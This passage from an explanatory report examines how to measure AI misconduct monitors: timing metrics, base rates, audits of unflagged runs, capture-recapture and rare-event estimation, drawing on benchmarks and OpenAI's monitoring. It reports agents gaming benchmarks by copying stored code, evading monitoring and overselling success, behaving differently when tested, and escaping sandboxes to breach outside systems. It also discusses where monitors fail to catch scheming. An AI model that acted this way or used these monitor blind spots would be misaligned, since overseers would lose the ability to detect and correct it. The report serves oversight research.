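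The early rate, like a mean delay, covers only detected cases, so a monitor can improve its score by not flagging difficult ones. When the team tried other models as the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest early rate, 0.97, compared with 0.89 for the standard judge and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4, but it also missed more runs. Multiplying the early rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs detected early. This was 0.85 for o4-mini and the standard judge and 0.86 for Claude Opus 4, or 92 or 93 of the 108 rogue runs for each.

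The mean gap has a different problem, because premature and late alarms cancel out. A monitor that fired five steps too early on half the runs and five steps too late on the rest would have a perfect mean gap of zero. The judge's mean gap of −0.4 partly hides such errors. Of its 103 detections, about seven came before the onset, typically by four steps, and about four came more than three steps after it. Reporting the shares of premature, timely and late alarms would avoid this problem.

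The length of the runs also affects the early rate. If an eight-step run has its onset at step 5, any alarm from then on counts as early because only four steps are left. On a larger set of 1,278 paired runs, the judge's early rate was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Real tasks can take many more than 20 steps. Extending the deadline from three steps to ten also raises the judge's early rate on the larger set, from 0.59 to 0.91.

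The larger set raises a more serious doubt about the judge.

| Language-model judge | Held-out set (216 runs) | Paired set (1,278 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Early rate | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Caught in time, of all rogue runs | 0.85 | 0.37 |

Felicia and colleagues consider the held-out figures the unbiased ones, because the clean runs in the paired set came from templates they had used to develop the detection patterns. This overlap could explain why the pattern matcher raised fewer false alarms on the paired set (18.6% instead of 77.8%). It does not explain why the judge missed so many more rogue runs. Until someone finds the reason, 0.85 is better read as the judge's result on one set of cases than as a general estimate of its performance.

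The judge's predictive value is just as sensitive to the choice of set. The 60% calculated earlier for a base rate of 8.1% falls to 13% with the paired set's figures. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even the held-out figures give a predictive value of only about 0.2%. For half its alarms to be correct at that base rate, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 31,000 clean runs without a false alarm, and the held-out set has 108 clean runs.

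### Small categories and circular grades

The held-out set has about 18 rogue runs in each category, so it provides little evidence about which kinds of misconduct are hard to detect in time. The judge had an early rate of 1.00 for supply chain attacks, destructive actions and resource hijacking, but the 95% Wilson interval for 18 of 18 starts at 82%. The lowest rate, 0.72 for privilege escalation, corresponds to about 13 of 18 and an interval of 49–88%, which overlaps the first. If those two categories were equally hard, a split as uneven as 18 and 13 would arise about 5% of the time. Six categories form 15 pairs, so the chance of seeing such a split in at least one pair is higher.

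The benchmark's difficulty grades are also a poor measure of subtlety. Felicia and colleagues describe the six categories as increasingly subtle, starting with data exfiltration and privilege escalation, but the judge's timing was worst on those two. They then grade categories as easy, medium or hard by the judge's own early rate. Using those grades to compare the judge with another monitor would repeat the circular definition discussed under case mix.

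*AutoMonitor-Bench* has a similar mismatch. Its designers expected specification gaming to be the most implicit category, but monitors missed sycophancy and bias more often. Subtlety probably varies too much within a category for one grade to fit every case. It would be better to grade the subtlety of each case before any monitor runs, as Henshaw and Karmakar did with their login scenarios.

### When does a failure begin?

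Onset is easy to define for a run that somebody wrote to order. In other runs, several steps may have a reasonable claim to be the beginning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 runs in which coding agents had failed at their tasks without anyone planting an error. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then checked each run and settled three points in time:

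- The decisive error, which determines the eventual failure, came at a median of step 7.
- The point of no recovery, after which the agent never got back on course, came at about step 12.
- The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

Agreement between the two people was good (kappas of 0.78 to 0.94), so the points are reasonably well defined. But judging the same monitor against different points gives very different results. In a run with these typical times, an alarm at step 14 would come seven steps after the decisive error and two steps after the point of no recovery, but two steps before anything visibly went wrong.

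The medians can also make the time to intervene look longer than it is. The median decisive error and the median point of no recovery are five steps apart, but Zhao and colleagues found that the median gap within a run was only one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap.

People and models may also disagree about the same run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Earlier researchers had labelled a decisive step by hand in 88 of them, but Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest fault that led to the failure.

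The fault began at the labelled step in 40 runs, before it in 37 (by a median of three steps), and after it in 11.

Part of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, and an earlier fault may have been harmless until then. A language model also produced all the new labels, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on how often people would agree with them. Even so, a shift of three steps is enough to overturn a score like the early rate in *StepShield*. If the true onset lies three steps before the label, an alarm one step after the label is four steps late. An alarm two steps before the label counts as premature, although it came one step after the true onset.

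One response is to label an interval instead of a single step. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 runs and marked a harm window in the harmful ones. It opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. They then split recall into three parts:

Recall = share flagged too early + share flagged within the window + share flagged too late

Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in a mean but not in these shares, which also count missed runs in the denominator. The benchmark covers decomposition attacks, in which the harmful goal comes from the user, and prompt injection, in which it comes from outside content. The next table gives results for four monitors on decomposition attacks, with each monitor flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

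| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag within the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the team chose each threshold on the same runs it used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate runs lowered the share within the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

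Not all the early flags are false alarms. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, only one came before any harmful content had appeared, and many of the others fell on preparatory steps. Starting the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. The start of the window is uncertain because language models chose it, and on 40 runs labelled twice they picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. A sensible report would give results for more than one plausible start and show whether the ranking of monitors changes.

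### Monitors trained on healthy runs

A monitor can also learn what healthy runs look like and flag departures from them, which requires no examples of failure for training. Dubey built monitors that turn each step into numbers describing the agent's output, uncertainty and actions. The monitors predict the next step and add up the prediction errors with CUSUM. The study covers 2,823 runs, and Dubey injected most of the failures at known steps. The main monitor detected some types of failure much better than others.

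| Type of failure | Share caught, range across datasets |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor mostly caught failures that change how the agent behaves and missed those that change only the content the agent works with. A single figure for its recall would therefore depend heavily on the mix of failure types in the test set.

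It would also depend on how long the runs continue after the onset. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that judges each step without memory of earlier ones. Among 1,002 runs with injected failures, the monitor with memory had a detection rate 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. A monitor with memory needs time to accumulate evidence, so the number of steps left after onset is part of the case mix, and a test set with long runs will favour such monitors.

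One test used 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, another research group's collection. The monitor's ROC area was 0.745, so it still tended to score failed runs higher than healthy ones. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about the same as flagging 5% of runs at random. The gap between ROC area and detection rate is even wider than in *AgentDecept*.

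Short runs explain much of the result. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the onset, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the 53 failures with nine or more steps left, which made up about 27 of its 37 detections in the whole collection.

On a second outside collection, ATBench, the ROC area was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It flagged 51% of runs with over-privileged actions and 4% of those with inaccurate information, which fits the pattern in the injected failures.

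False-alarm rates can change just as much between settings. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and the area under its ROC curve fell to 0.527. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the new model raised the area to 0.885. A threshold chosen on a test set may therefore be useless when the model changes, even if the monitor is sound.

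Some direct evidence also suggests that injected failures differ from natural ones. In 30 runs without any injected error, 11 failed, and the monitors ranked these failures no better than chance (areas of 0.31 to 0.42). Seven of the 11 stopped without an answer, and a trivial check of the final step caught all seven. Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion. The agents in these runs also produced more random output than usual, and 36% of the healthy runs set off a false alarm even with the baseline adjusted for this. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the detection rates in the table apply to natural failures.

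### Warnings from partial runs

Because onsets are so hard to label, some researchers train monitors without them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, used only the final outcome of each run. Their monitor reads a run step by step and estimates the chance that it will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the warning horizon. They measured the earliness of a warning by how much of the run was left. If a failed run has *T* steps and the first alarm comes at step *A*, then

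Lead = (*T* − *A*) / *T*, or 0 if there was no alarm before the end

Recall, averaged over horizons, ranged from 56% to 93% across four sets of tasks, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% of successful runs. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a horizon of three steps gave a recall of 99.7% and an average lead of 16.5% of the run. With an unlimited horizon, recall fell to 87.8% and the average lead rose to 55.3%. The average lead covers all failed runs, including those the monitor missed. False alarms on τ²-Bench exceeded the 10% target at every horizon, reaching about 13%.

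A simple statistical baseline in the study caught every failed run on three of the four sets, but on average it did so with only 4–8% of the run left. On τ²-Bench, where runs average 15.5 steps, that is about one step before the end.

Lead also has a weakness. It is counted back from the end of the run, not forward from an error, so an alarm at the first step of a run that later fails gets almost the maximum lead, even if the agent has done nothing wrong yet. A monitor could achieve such leads by learning which tasks agents usually fail. This could have happened here, because every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

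An alarm with a long lead may also come too late to help. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median failure lasted 27 steps and the typical point of no recovery was around step 12. An alarm at step 16 of such a run would have a lead of about 40% but would come after the point of no recovery.

Their own test instead measured warnings against the point of no recovery. A language model read partial runs and judged whether each had already passed it. The model was right in 82% of its alarms but caught at most 28.8% of the lost runs. It flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery, and its median lead time was zero.

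Giving the monitor the task's main requirements as well as its name raised the share of lost runs it caught from 18.2% to 28.8%. For failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. Some early failures are almost undetectable from the agent's behaviour unless the monitor can compare that behaviour with what the user asked for.

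## Measuring AI monitors in deployment

Every run in a test set is labelled, so evaluators can count the incidents a monitor missed. In deployment, reviewers rarely check unflagged runs, which is an extreme case of verification bias. They therefore don't know how many incidents the monitor missed, and they can't calculate sensitivity without that number. They can still find the predictive value by checking the alarms, and they can estimate the false-positive rate well because almost every unflagged run is harmless.

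Some incidents that a monitor misses will never be discovered, however long the follow-up, unlike interval cases in cancer screening. An agent that quietly weakens a security check, or reports that a test passed without running it, may cause no problem that people would trace back to the agent.

### OpenAI's monitoring figures

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It assigns a category and a severity, and people review the suspicious cases. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the results of the first five months:

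- The monitor read tens of millions of trajectories.
- About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts.
- No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level.
- The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

The first figure measures coverage. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, mainly in custom or local setups, but that could still amount to almost 10,000 runs for every 10 million.

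The 1,000 alerts mainly measure the reviewers' workload. They come from fewer than 1 in 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to review. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misconduct, so the number of genuine incidents was smaller. Red-teaming is also the only part of the traffic where the number of attempts is known, so the share of those attempts that the monitor flagged would be a true sensitivity, though only for the kinds of attack that staff had thought of.

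A low alert rate can mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success, each in around 2% of sessions. Each rate is at least 200 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The agents, users and definitions of severity were different, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI's monitor failed, but it does show how much the count depends on what people look for.

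The highest severity level is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. By the rule of three, a record of no alerts at this level is compatible with an expected number of alerts of up to about three. If the monitor catches half of such incidents, there could have been about six, and if it catches 1%, about 300. The monitor can detect some attempts at concealment, since it caught an agent that had split up a suspicious payload so that no single step looked wrong. But a scheming model would presumably try harder to hide, and sensitivity may well be lowest for the most serious incidents.

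OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that this test is easier for the monitor than real deployment. By October, OpenAI was evaluating a newer system with tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

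### Why agreement with staff reports is misleading

The fourth figure, full agreement with employees' reports, mainly reflects overt incidents because those are the ones employees mostly notice and report, even though it looks the most like a sensitivity. In this invented example, the monitor catches 95% of 100 overt incidents and 10% of 900 subtle ones.

| | Incidents | Monitor caught | Staff reported | Both |
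|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 100 | 95 | 40 | 38 |
| Subtle | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 185 | 40 | 38 |

The monitor caught 38 of the 40 reported incidents (95%), but only 185 of all 1,000 (18.5%). It would still have caught 95% of the reported incidents if it had caught no subtle incidents.

The monitor also found 147 incidents that staff had not reported. OpenAI's monitor also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Such finds are good evidence that a monitor is useful, but we can't tell from them how many incidents both the monitor and the staff missed (813 in the example).

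### Capture-recapture

Biologists have a method for estimating the number of animals they never see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If 20% of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about 20% of all the fish. Applied to incidents, this capture-recapture estimate is

Total incidents ≈ (caught by monitor × reported by staff) / found by both

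In the example, the estimate is 185 × 40 / 38, or about 195 incidents, when there are really 1,000. This estimate implies that the monitor and the staff together missed only about eight.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the monitor is as likely to catch an incident that staff reported as one they didn't. That assumption fails here because overt incidents are easier for both to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate could also be too high if staff didn't report some incidents because the monitor had already flagged them, which would shrink the overlap.

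Separating the stages helps only with the overt incidents, for which the formula gives 95 × 40 / 38 = 100. For the subtle incidents, it gives 90 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Even if staff had reported nine subtle incidents, the overlap would probably be zero, one or two. The estimate would be 810 with an overlap of one and 405 with an overlap of two, and there would be no estimate with an overlap of zero.

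A second language model is a poor substitute for staff reports, because two models may well miss the same things. Sources that use different evidence are better. For example, a model in one of AISI's tests tried to cheat by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert in AISI's own systems. But security software and monitors that read transcripts are both more likely to catch blatant behavior, so they are not fully independent either. A random sample of runs is independent of the monitor by design.

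### Auditing the unflagged runs

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, and reviewers confirm 200 of the flagged ones as incidents. Auditors then read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no incidents. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of unflagged runs, or 10,000 runs, could still contain one. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 2% (200 / 10,200) to 100%.

At five minutes a run, this audit would take 250 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least half of all incidents, auditors would have to rule out more than 200 misses in 10 million runs. They would need to review about 150,000 runs and find no incidents, which would take one person about seven years of working time. Showing a sensitivity of 90% would require reviewing about 1.35 million runs with the same result.

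Automated auditors are much cheaper. In OpenAI's newer system, probes on the model's activations flag traffic for a language model to review. The company is still studying whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged traffic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. In the example, 5% would be 500,000 runs. If none of them contained an incident, at most about 60 incidents would remain among all the unflagged runs, and sensitivity would be at least 77%.

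That limit applies only to incidents the reviewer can recognise. If the reviewer recognises one subtle incident in ten, up to about 600 could remain. An audit by a model therefore measures how many of the incidents the reviewer recognises are missed by the probes, and people still have to check for incidents the reviewer misses. Human auditors can also overlook subtle misconduct, especially in long technical runs.

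Auditors also learn nothing about traffic they don't sample. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system. They found that between May and July 2026 the system may have failed to review about 10% of the traffic it should have monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If that 10% went unreviewed and incidents were as common in it as elsewhere, a monitor with 80% sensitivity on the traffic it reviewed would have caught 72% of all incidents.

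Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. Diario TI reports that the traffic being sampled included incidents from the company's cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, an incident has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed, and the chance of reviewing at least one of 100 separate incidents is only 18%.

### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

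A random audit spends most of its effort on runs that are almost certainly harmless. If the monitor's score carries some information, auditors can find more missed incidents by reading a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weights. If a run had a probability *π* of selection, an incident found in it counts as 1/*π* incidents:

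Estimated missed incidents = Σ 1/*π*ᵢ, summed over the incidents found

The following audit covers about as many runs as the first one.

| Monitor's score | Unflagged runs | Runs read | Weight | Incidents found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Middling | 990,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

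The monitor missed an estimated 1,040 incidents, which puts its sensitivity at 200 / 1,240, or 16%. A simple random audit would have included only about three of the 10,000 runs just below the threshold and would probably have found none of the incidents there.

Almost all of the estimate comes from a single incident in the middle group. The Wilson interval for that group is about 180 to 5,600 missed incidents. The low group is even more uncertain, because finding no incidents in 1,000 runs is compatible with up to 27,000 incidents among nine million. The simple audit had an upper limit of 10,000 for all unflagged runs combined.

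Weighted audits are therefore good at finding incidents the monitor almost flagged, but poor at finding those it gave low scores, which are likely to be the subtlest. Auditors can partly compensate by also selecting runs for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, they could read more of the runs in which an agent had access to passwords or live systems, because a missed incident there could do the most harm. Every run needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for runs that could never be sampled.

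### Estimating how often misconduct occurs

If developers knew how often agents misbehave, they could compare the expected number of incidents with the number caught. But rare behaviour is hard to measure directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave only its single most predictable response to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 sampled responses per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

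To avoid taking so many samples, the team turned to importance sampling, which uses the same kind of weights as the audit above. They altered the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as one thousandth of an answer. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can, or the estimate will omit some of the harm.

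Those estimates are for one question at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what will happen across far more questions than anyone has tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability *p* that a response shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
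3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the rarer, riskier questions that a large deployment will include.

Along this line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a *p* of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. The riskiest question in 10,000 should have a *p* of about 0.56%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2.1%.

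When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is impressive for such a long extrapolation and may be enough to decide whether a model needs more safety work, but it is much too rough for calculating a monitor's sensitivity. If the forecast is 1,000 incidents and the monitor has caught 200, its sensitivity appears to be 20%. If the forecast could be off by a factor of ten either way, the true sensitivity could be from 2% to 100%. The method also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones.

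Both methods need a judge, an automatic check that decides whether each response shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues checked for particular wording in their misuse tests, such as a key word from the dangerous instructions, while Angell and colleagues used a language model trained to score harm. If *b* is the true rate of the behaviour, the rate they measure is

Measured rate = *b* × judge's sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × judge's false-positive rate

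Suppose the true rate of an event is 1 in 10,000. The estimated rate would be 1 in 100,000 with a judge that misses 90% of cases and raises no false alarms, but about 11 in 10,000 with one that catches 90% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More samples would reduce the random error in either estimate but not the bias. If the judge and the monitor miss the same subtle cases, the monitor's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

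Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoided using a judge by studying excessively long or repetitive responses, which a computer can measure directly. Their method estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of less extreme ones. If 10% of prompts produce a response above a first length, 10% of those exceed a second length, and 20% of those exceed the target, the probability of exceeding the target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. This works when severity rises gradually, but an agent either leaks a password or doesn't, with no obvious intermediate steps.

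They generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, so they describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates rates of misbehaviour under realistic conditions, loses resolution when events are rare enough.

Models can also behave differently in tests and in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats a model's awareness of being tested as a threat to the validity of its fixed tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six OpenAI models in a study respected warnings less often in a test than in similar situations from real Codex use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A misconduct rate taken from this test would therefore have been too high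 for deployment, and a monitor's sensitivity calculated from that rate would have been too low.

This probably happened because the models often misjudged the test's purpose. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts in which they inferred the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of attempts in which they thought the test was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions. The test matched real situations only approximately, and another test could be wrong in the opposite direction.

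### Searching for unlabelled misconduct

The methods so far rely on someone describing the misconduct in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces a tool for finding kinds of misconduct that nobody has described. The tool compares groups of runs, such as different models working on the same tasks, and directs people to actions that are unusually common in one group.

The tool splits each run into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without the details of the task. It then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. At each point on the map it calculates

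Difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A reviewer looks at the areas with the largest differences and decides whether the actions there are misconduct or just a different way of working.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite deleted code, one cluster came mostly from the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the project's stored history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An existing monitor could easily have missed the copying. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified the action as routine until they gave it a report describing the exploit.

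They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case. They did not report precision and recall, because the tool flags candidates for people to judge.

| Collection | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks solvable only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (fixing software faults) | 3 | 29 |

This saves a lot of work, but finding the first case is different from finding most of them. The tool also needs groups that differ, so it would show no difference if every model copied the old code equally often. A single serious incident would not form a cluster either. On SWE-bench, the exploit made up only 2% of one model's actions, but that was still 79 actions. In deployment, developers could compare model versions or teams of users, though they would also find many harmless differences in the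 work itself.

Discovering a new kind of misconduct can lower a monitor's measured sensitivity for a past period. Suppose a monitor caught 90 of 100 known incidents, and a search of the stored records then finds 100 incidents of a new kind, none of which it flagged. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. Any sensitivity figure for a deployed monitor should therefore be reported with the kinds of misconduct it covers. The discovery can also help improve the monitor. Adding descriptions of the newly found behaviour to the instructions of weaker language-model judges raised their areas under the ROC curve by up to 0.065.

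### Where the medical analogy fails

A tumour usually grows for months or years before it causes symptoms, but an agent can delete a database with one command, so its actions may show no early stage. A monitor that reads sessions after they end, as OpenAI's did in March, can't prevent this kind of harm, however sensitive it is. To prevent it, a monitor has to intervene before the agent runs the command, when any warning signs would be in the agent's reasoning or activations. For these incidents, sensitivity by stage is less useful than the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks.

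Other incidents develop in stages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in the evaluations where the incident began. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face, Diario TI reports. In the terms used for sepsis, these intervals are the detection delay and the lead time.

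The replay is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident. A live case from September is more convincing. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But these times leave out any escapes the monitors missed.

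AI systems also change much faster than diseases. Rogers and colleagues could pool 170 studies of liver tests because liver cancer changes little from year to year. A new model version can behave differently, and Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after a change of model. Evidence about one version may therefore be out of date before auditors have collected enough of it. If the 3,000 audited runs come equally from three versions, each version has only 1,000, and the upper limit on its rate of missed incidents rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Pooling the versions brings the limit back to 0.1%, but this is valid only if the monitor works equally well on all of them.

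A monitor's sensitivity on one generation of models is likely to overstate its sensitivity on the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Unlike a tumour, a model may also recognise that it is being observed and change its behaviour. Developers can check for a drop in sensitivity by repeating the same planted incidents with each new version, provided that the new model does not recognise them as tests.
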